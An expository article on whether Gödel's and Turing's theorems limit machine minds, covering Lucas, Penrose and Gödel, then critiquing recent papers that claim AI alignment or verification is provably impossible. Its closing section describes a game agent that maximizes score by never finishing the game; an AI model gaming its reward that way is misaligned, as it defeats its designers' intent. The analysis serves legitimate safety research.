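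Putnam and E. Mark Gold studied trial-and-error procedures of this kind in 1965. Lucas himself explains human consistency in a rather similar way, as our resolve to remove any contradiction that appears by withdrawing one side of it.

Turing had already made the general point in a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in February 1947, when he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". He added that the theorems place no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not expected to be infallible.

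### Seeing that a Gödel sentence is true

Most critics have focused on step 4. Hilary Putnam raised the standard objection in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. Gödel's proof shows that *if* F is consistent, then G_F is true. But F can prove this conditional too, so the person has no advantage yet. To gain one, the person has to know that F is consistent, which a consistent F cannot prove. The argument therefore requires people to be able to tell whether any given system is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this "highly implausible" and reports a wide consensus that the argument fails.

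Experts cannot always tell whether a formal system is consistent. In July 1932 Alonzo Church wrote to Gödel suggesting that the incompleteness results would not apply to Church's own new system of logic. His students Stephen Kleene and Rosser later proved that the system was inconsistent, a problem Church had not seen.

Franzén reaches the same verdict in his sixth chapter, on minds and computers. In general, we have no idea whether a system's Gödel sentence is true. A clear case is his example of PA with Goldbach's conjecture added as an axiom.

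Lucas anticipated this objection and conceded that there is "no absolute proof" of a machine's consistency. He replied that the second theorem only rules out a formal proof inside the system, and that a mind can still argue informally from outside it. He also thought that we have to assume our own consistency if we are to think at all. The appeal to informal argument is reasonable for PA, though a machine that uses ZFC can also prove PA consistent. But Lucas needs it to work for whatever system the mechanist names. A program that matched all of a person's mathematical ability would presumably be very large, and it is hard to see how anyone could tell by inspecting it that it would never produce a contradiction.

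Lucas has a better reply. If the mechanist offers F as a model of Lucas's own mind, and Lucas is consistent, then F must be consistent too. In 1967 the philosopher Paul Benacerraf worked out what follows from this. Suppose I could prove both that F produces exactly the arithmetic I can prove and that everything I can prove is true. I could then conclude that F is consistent and prove G_F, which F does not prove, so F would not match me. So I cannot establish both things, but I may still be a machine as long as I can't establish which one.

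There is also no general method for outdoing one system after another. Turing showed in 1939 that if you start with PA and keep adding consistency statements, continuing through the infinite ordinals, you can prove every true sentence of the form "every number has this checkable property". But at the infinite stages someone has to choose a description of the stage reached, and no algorithm makes all of these choices correctly. For Lucas to be right, minds would have to be able to make them correctly, and nobody has given evidence that they can.

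### Penrose's versions

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He applied it to the methods that mathematicians share, rather than to one person's mind, and combined it with a theory of physics. As Feferman explains, Penrose believes that the mind has a physical explanation, but that current physics cannot provide it.

In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Roger Penrose restated the argument in terms of Turing machines. Suppose a procedure A takes a program and an input, and halts only if that program would run forever on that input.

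1. Apply A to each program with the program's own number as the input. This is a computation that depends on one number, so it is itself one of the programs, say program k.
2. Now apply A to program k with input k. This is the same computation as running program k on input k.
3. If that computation halted, A would have wrongly certified that it runs forever. So it does run forever, and A never certifies this.

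Someone who knows that A makes no mistakes can therefore know something that A cannot establish. But this again assumes that the person knows that A is reliable. Lucas deliberately avoided this version of the argument. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a retrospective on his paper, Lucas (2003) says that Turing's theorem is easier to prove and applies directly to machines, but that Gödel's theorem gave him "something more".

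The 1994 book also contains a new argument that tries not to rely on outside knowledge that F is consistent. Suppose that I am F. I am confident that my methods lead only to truths, so on this supposition the system F plus "I am F" is sound, and its Gödel sentence is true. But I have just derived that sentence from the supposition that I am F, so the enlarged system should also prove it, which is impossible. Therefore, Penrose concludes, I am not F.

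The philosopher David Chalmers objected in 1995 that confidence in one's own soundness leads to a contradiction whether or not one is a machine. A simplified version of his point uses the sentence S, "I will never accept S". If I am certain that everything I accept is true, I can reason that accepting S would make it false, so I will never accept it. But this is what S states, so I have now accepted S. Penrose's contradiction may therefore come from assuming that I know I am sound, rather than from assuming that I am a machine.

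*Penrose's Gödelian argument*, Feferman's review of Penrose's 1994 book, lists several technical errors. For example, Penrose states that adding its Gödel sentence to a consistent system always gives another consistent system. PA plus ¬Con(PA) is a counterexample. It is consistent, but its Gödel sentence implies that PA is consistent, which contradicts the added axiom. So even a consistent reasoner can become inconsistent by accepting their own Gödel sentence. Feferman did not think the errors were enough to defeat Penrose's case. He also agreed with Penrose's conclusion, finding a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote that the argument "does nothing for me personally to bolster that point of view".

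Penrose has since applied his view to current AI. According to TubeGraph's summary of a video interview, he objects to the term "artificial intelligence" because he thinks real intelligence requires consciousness, and he suggests speaking of artificial cleverness instead. He argues that a computer follows its rules without knowing why they are true, and that only understanding why they are true lets people go beyond them. In the case of PA, however, the explanation of why the rules lead only to truths is a proof that ZFC can formalize. Gödel's theorems have no bearing on whether a computer that produces this proof is conscious.

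### Gödel's own conclusion

Gödel drew a weaker conclusion in a 1951 lecture, that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the power of any finite machine", or some Diophantine problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no human mind could ever settle them by proof. He called this disjunction a "mathematically established fact".

Assume that an ideal mathematician proves only truths. If some formal system F proves exactly the arithmetic that this mathematician can prove, then F is sound, and by the first theorem there is an equation that has no solution, although F cannot prove that it has none. The mathematician cannot prove this either, and cannot refute it because it is true, so the problem is absolutely unsolvable. If no such F exists, then no machine matches the ideal mathematician.

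Gödel believed that the mind surpasses every machine, because he thought human reason would be fatally irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. But he recognized that this was a philosophical conviction and that his theorems were compatible with either alternative. They show that every suitable formal system leaves some truths unproved, but not whether any truths are beyond the ideal mathematician.

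In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I* (2018), the philosopher Peter Koellner makes this more exact by setting out axioms for what a given formal system can prove, what an idealized human mind can prove, and what is true. Gödel's disjunction follows from these axioms. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that the axioms are not enough to prove that the mind surpasses every machine, even though they seem to include every assumption in Lucas's argument and Penrose's 1989 argument.

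The disjunction also applies only to an idealized mind, one that has unlimited time and makes no mistakes. An actual person proves a finite number of theorems in a lifetime, and a trivial program could print any finite list. Koellner is skeptical of the terms of the debate.

### Language models and the proofs of 2026

A language model is a program, not a formal system. It computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and usually picks one at random using those probabilities. The computation follows exact rules, but they are not rules of inference for the sentences it produces. The model can contradict itself, even within a single conversation, without going on to assert everything. It can also adopt new axioms that a user supplies.

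Still, any fixed program that asserts only truths of arithmetic must leave some out. An algorithm can list every arithmetical sentence the program would ever assert, for any input and any outcome of its random choices, but no algorithm can list exactly the truths of arithmetic. The same limit applies to a person whose mathematical output is computable. Today's language models sometimes assert false things, so they don't meet the condition of asserting only truths.

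AI systems have begun to settle famous open problems. *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (GeekRadar, December 2026) describes how an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. The same week, an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces, as *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) recounts. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, October 2026) presents a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long the logic problem 3-SAT takes to solve.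 An Anthropic model found the core algorithm with no human input.

Gödel's theorems do not prevent a machine from proving any particular theorem that people can prove, including the Gödel sentence of Peano arithmetic (PA). They are about which proofs exist, not how long it takes to find them. If a theorem has a proof in Lean or in ZFC, a very simple program that goes through all possible proofs will eventually find it, though perhaps not within the lifetime of the universe.

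These successes do not refute Lucas or Penrose, because their claim is about what machines can do in principle. Lucas expected machines to outdo people in many respects, and claimed only that for every machine there is at least one truth that it cannot prove but a mind can see. He allowed that a sufficiently complicated system of "valves and relays" might have a mind of its own, but said it would then no longer count as a machine. That exception would not apply to a language model running on an ordinary computer, which remains a Turing machine in the mathematical sense however complicated it becomes. But such a model can already do what Lucas says a mind does with PA: it can explain why PA's axioms are true of the natural numbers and conclude that PA is consistent and its Gödel sentence true. Lucas would answer that the model has its own Gödel sentence, but he would then have to show that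 he can see that this sentence is true.

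## Does incompleteness make AI impossible to verify or align?

Verifying a program means proving that it meets an exact requirement, and aligning an AI system means making it pursue the aims its designers intend. Several recent papers argue that mathematical logic rules out one or both for any sufficiently capable AI. Most of them cite Gödel, but their proofs depend mainly on a theorem by Turing about programs.

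### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm gives the right answer in every case. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that applies it to the program's own code and then does the opposite of what it predicts, which would make the prediction wrong.

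In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice generalized this to other properties of what programs compute. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it has the property. Rice's theorem covers only behavior, so an algorithm can still easily tell whether a program's code is under 100 lines long. But "never outputs anything harmful" is a property of behavior, once someone defines "harmful" exactly, so no algorithm can sort all possible programs into safe and unsafe ones.

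### A safe program that F cannot prove safe

Gödel's second theorem gives a specific example. Let F be any system that meets its conditions. Consider a program that checks every finite string of symbols in turn and prints a forbidden symbol if it finds a proof of 0 = 1 in F. Call a program safe if it never prints the forbidden symbol.

1. If F is consistent, there is no such proof, so the program is safe.
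2. F can prove that the program is safe if and only if F is consistent.
3. So if F proved that the program is safe, F would also prove Con(F), which the second theorem rules out.

The system F plus Con(F) proves that the program is safe, though the same problem arises for a program that searches for contradictions in this larger system. If F is PA, then ZFC proves the program safe. F itself can prove that the program will not print the symbol in its first million steps, or in any other fixed number of steps, because that takes only a finite check.

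For every suitable F, then, some safe program is not provably safe in F. This leaves open whether F can prove the safety of a program designed to be verified. F cannot prove the contradiction-searching program safe because that program's safety depends on F's own consistency, and an engineer has no reason to build a useful system that way.

### From all programs to one program

*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), a Substack essay, starts with an imagined "alignment oracle" that can determine, for any language model and any prompt, whether the model will ever output a sentence that advocates violence. For any Turing machine, one can write a trivial "language model" that simulates the machine, outputs a harmless sentence at each step, and advocates violence if the machine halts. The oracle would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

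This proof is correct, but the essay then concludes that preventing language models from advocating violence is itself impossible. A program that only prints "hello" is a counterexample to the general inference, since it never advocates violence and anyone can prove this by reading its code. Turing's and Rice's theorems imply that every verifier fails on some program, but that program can be different for each verifier. For any single program, either the trivial algorithm that always answers "safe" or the one that always answers "unsafe" gives the right answer, though proving which one does takes work.

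Some properties can be verified even in programs far more general than the "hello" program. A program that can run any other program can be given a final stage that replaces the forbidden symbol with a blank. The result can still carry out every possible computation, and examining the final stage is enough to prove that it never prints the symbol. Most safety properties that people care about are much harder to enforce, but the difficulty does not follow from generality alone.

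The essay's practical advice is milder than its claim that hard alignment is "mathematically provably impossible". It calls the demand for perfect behavior in all circumstances a "straw man", says most alignment researchers do not make that demand, and describes their work on reducing risk as worthwhile.

A journal article also moves from a claim about all systems to a claim about each one. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (PNAS Nexus, 2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues say they have proved that perfect alignment of AI agents is "mathematically unattainable", particularly as models approach general intelligence. King's College London, where senior author Hector Zenil works, repeats the claim in its announcement, *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development*. Zenil and his coauthors instead propose "managed misalignment",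 in which agents with partly overlapping goals compete so that no single one dominates.

The proof, in the article's *Supplementary Information of Neurodivergent Influenceability in Agentic AI*, concerns convergence, which means that an agent's outputs eventually settle into a stable pattern. The authors describe an agent that simulates a Turing machine and whose outputs settle if and only if the machine halts, so no algorithm can decide convergence for all agents. They then say that the same holds for this agent "and by extension, any LLM AI agent". That does not follow, because an agent that gives the same answer every time provably converges. Convergence also differs from alignment, since an agent could settle on harmful outputs or vary forever among harmless ones.

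They argue from Gödel that a general AI working within a formal system will encounter propositions that are true but unprovable in that system. It will then have to rely on heuristics or outside data, which may make its behavior unpredictable. As the previous section explained, an AI need not be a formal system or work within one. Even for an AI that does, unprovable sentences do not lead to unpredictable behavior. For example, a program that searches for a proof for an hour and then prints "unknown" is easy to predict. An earlier version, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025), also attributes unprovable truths to "any sufficiently expressive formal system", without requiring that an algorithm can recognize the axioms. Without that requirement, the claim is false, because a system whose axioms are all the truths of arithmetic is very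 expressive and can prove every one of them.

Their proposed remedy does not follow from the theorems either. According to the supplement, the probability of all the agents becoming harmful falls exponentially as their number grows, if their objectives are "orthogonal". That calculation requires the agents' failures to be nearly independent, but agents with different objectives could still share a flaw. The experiments were ten ethical debates among language models, totalling 1,029 comments. Contrarian participants changed opinions more often among open models than among proprietary ones. This may be a useful finding about those models, but it is not evidence that alignment is impossible. Every debate had a fixed stopping rule, such as a limit of 50 comments or 45 minutes, so the halting problem did not arise.

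### Systems that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) accept that no algorithm can verify an arbitrary AI, but argue that engineers don't have to start with one. Engineers can begin with a finite set of components proved to have some property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This gives an infinite set of systems that all provably have the property.

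Melo and colleagues also want every system to halt within a fixed number of steps. An ordinary neural network does so each time it runs, since it performs a fixed amount of arithmetic. If its input is always L bits long and a "judge function" can determine whether any output is acceptable, an algorithm can verify the network by trying all 2^L inputs. This is infeasible when L is large, so they suggest running the judge function alongside the network. Whenever the judge rejects an output, the system substitutes a dummy output that the judge accepts.

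An agent that calls a language model in an open-ended loop might never halt, even if each call does. They propose giving such an agent a step counter, or some other mechanism that forces it into a final state.

Halting is not enough by itself to make a program's safety provable, although Melo and colleagues sometimes write as if it were. For example, a program could take a number n, print the forbidden symbol if n codes a proof of 0 = 1 in F, and print "hello" otherwise. It halts on every input, but F cannot prove that it is safe on all of them. The exhaustive check works only because Melo and colleagues also limit the length of the input.

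With both limits in place, the remaining obstacles are the resources needed for checking and the choice of a judge function. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that a system that always halts may still be misaligned, and that defining the judge function is the main difficulty in practice.

### Gumbau Mezquita's unverifiability theorem

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) makes the most detailed of these impossibility arguments in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. He argues that no algorithm for certifying the safety of general AI can avoid all mistakes, recognize every safe system and run in a reasonable time all at once. He also argues that no algorithm can establish in advance that a general AI will stay safe as it modifies itself.

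He states Gödel's theorem correctly, including the conditions that popular versions omit. But his argument relies mostly on Rice's theorem, and his use of Gödel has two problems.

The first is his claim that first-order logic is too weak for reasoning about a general AI and "does not contain PA". But PA is itself a first-order theory. He means that no set of first-order axioms has the ordinary natural numbers as its only model. This is true, but verification does not require such a set. Although PA has nonstandard models, it proves many facts about programs, and everything it proves is true of the ordinary numbers.

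The second problem is that his argument skips a step. Because there are truths that F cannot prove, he concludes that there are cases in which "the AGI is genuinely safe" but F cannot prove it. Gödel's theorem gives a sentence that F cannot prove, but that sentence need not be about the safety of any AI. The contradiction-searching program shows that there is a safe program that F cannot prove safe, but to reach a conclusion about a particular AI, he would need an argument about that AI's design.

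He adds that a verifier based on F must either miss some safe systems or issue false certificates. But missing some safe systems may be acceptable. A cautious verifier can approve the systems for which it has a proof of safety and reject all others. If F is sound and the proofs are about the right property, the verifier never approves an unsafe system. It also rejects some safe ones, so designers have to build systems that it can approve.

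Gumbau Mezquita's reply to Melo and colleagues relies on Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite set of objects with relations among them, and it can represent a computer with limited memory and time. For each Turing machine, there is a sentence that describes a complete run ending in a halt, and some finite structure satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts. An algorithm that produced Trakhtenbrot's list would therefore solve the halting problem, because one could run the machine while watching the list for the negation of its sentence, which would appear if the machine never halted.

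Gumbau Mezquita concludes that restricting AI to finite machines does not help, because a general guarantee would have to cover every finite hardware configuration. He concedes that an algorithm can check any one fixed finite system by exhaustive search, but adds that this can be intractable in the worst case. That is a serious practical objection, but people who deploy an AI system usually want a guarantee about that particular system.

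Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a single procedure that recognizes every fact true of all finite structures, but mathematicians can still prove particular ones. For example, a short induction proves that if you put finitely many objects in a strict order, one of them comes last.

His second reply is that a self-modifying system may change after someone has checked it. He represents self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor, and assumes the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Under some further technical conditions, Rice's theorem then implies that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the rule preserves that program's safety status. He infers that lasting safety can be certified only for a system whose behavior has stopped changing.

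That inference again applies a result about programs in general to each individual program. Gumbau Mezquita himself uses "halts on every input" as an example of a safety property. Suppose that each successor first runs its predecessor on input 0. If the answer is 0, the successor loops forever. If the answer is anything else, it runs its predecessor on its own input and adds 1 to the result. This rule meets his conditions. For example, it turns a program that always outputs 0, which is safe, into one that never halts. But if the first program outputs 1 on every input, its successors output 2, 3, 4, and so on. Their behavior never stops changing, but a simple induction proves that they all halt on every input.

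He recognizes that a designer can avoid his theorem by allowing only a small, fixed set of self-modifications, though this gives up some capacity for self-improvement. He also discusses requiring the AI to supply a proof of safety before it acts, which the verifier can check quickly. This requirement undercuts his argument that any adequate supervisor of a general AI must itself be a general AI, which would then need its own supervisor. A proof checker can be a simple program even if finding the proof took great ability.

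His results on testing are sounder. A verifier that only tests a system on finitely many inputs can't rule out failure on others. But a verifier can also examine the program's code, which is how we know that the "hello" program is safe on untested inputs.

### Chaitin's version

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin gave a version of the first theorem in terms of program length. For any programming language and any consistent, effectively axiomatized theory F that contains Q, there is a number L such that F cannot prove, of any particular string, that it requires a program longer than L bits. All but finitely many strings do require a longer program, because there are only finitely many programs of L bits or fewer.

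To see why, consider a program that searches the proofs in F for one showing that some string has no program of L bits or fewer, then prints that string and stops. Storing L takes only about log₂ L bits, and the rest of the code has a fixed length, so for a large enough L the whole program is shorter than L bits. If it printed a string, that string would have a program shorter than L bits. F could confirm this by following the computation, so F would contradict itself.

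Chaitin concluded that incompleteness arises because a theorem cannot contain more information than the axioms. He compared proving such a theorem to deriving a twenty-pound theorem from ten pounds of axioms. Franzén rejected this explanation in his 2005 book because a simple axiom can have theorems of any complexity. For example, "every number equals itself" implies that n = n for each n, including numbers that no short program can output. Chaitin's theorem limits what F can prove *about* complexity, but it does not imply that F cannot prove complex statements on other subjects.

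*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) draws a conclusion about content filters from Chaitin's argument, but the unprovable sentence in the proof is about program length, not whether any content is harmful.

### Gödel as an analogy

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, is more careful in comparing his results with Gödel's. Hallucinations are fluent but false or unsupported statements by a language model. Karpowicz treats a model's answer as the outcome of an auction in which the model's internal components compete for influence. He proves that, under stated conditions, no way of combining the components can have four desirable properties at once, including truthfulness and not producing more confidence than the components justify. He says this does not show that every model or every answer must fail. He offers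 the comparison with Gödel as speculation, "not as premises or consequences of the formal theorems".

By contrast, Banerjee and colleagues use incompleteness as a premise in a 2024 paper, according to Karpowicz. They argue that a language model cannot verify its own responses because its training data are incomplete. This confuses Gödel's sense of incompleteness with the everyday one, in which data are incomplete if they leave out some facts. Gödel's theorem does not show which facts a training set leaves out.

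### What a proof of safety is about

In all the examples above, "safe" had an exact definition, such as never printing a certain symbol. Gödel's theorem does not apply to the claim that an AI system's values are good until someone formalizes that claim as an arithmetical sentence. That sentence may or may not be provable in a given system.

The formalization can also be wrong, even when the proof is correct. Melo and colleagues mention an agent whose designers want it to finish a game but reward it for its score. The agent may discover a way to score more by never finishing. A proof that it achieves the highest possible score could be correct, and the agent would still not do what its designers wanted.
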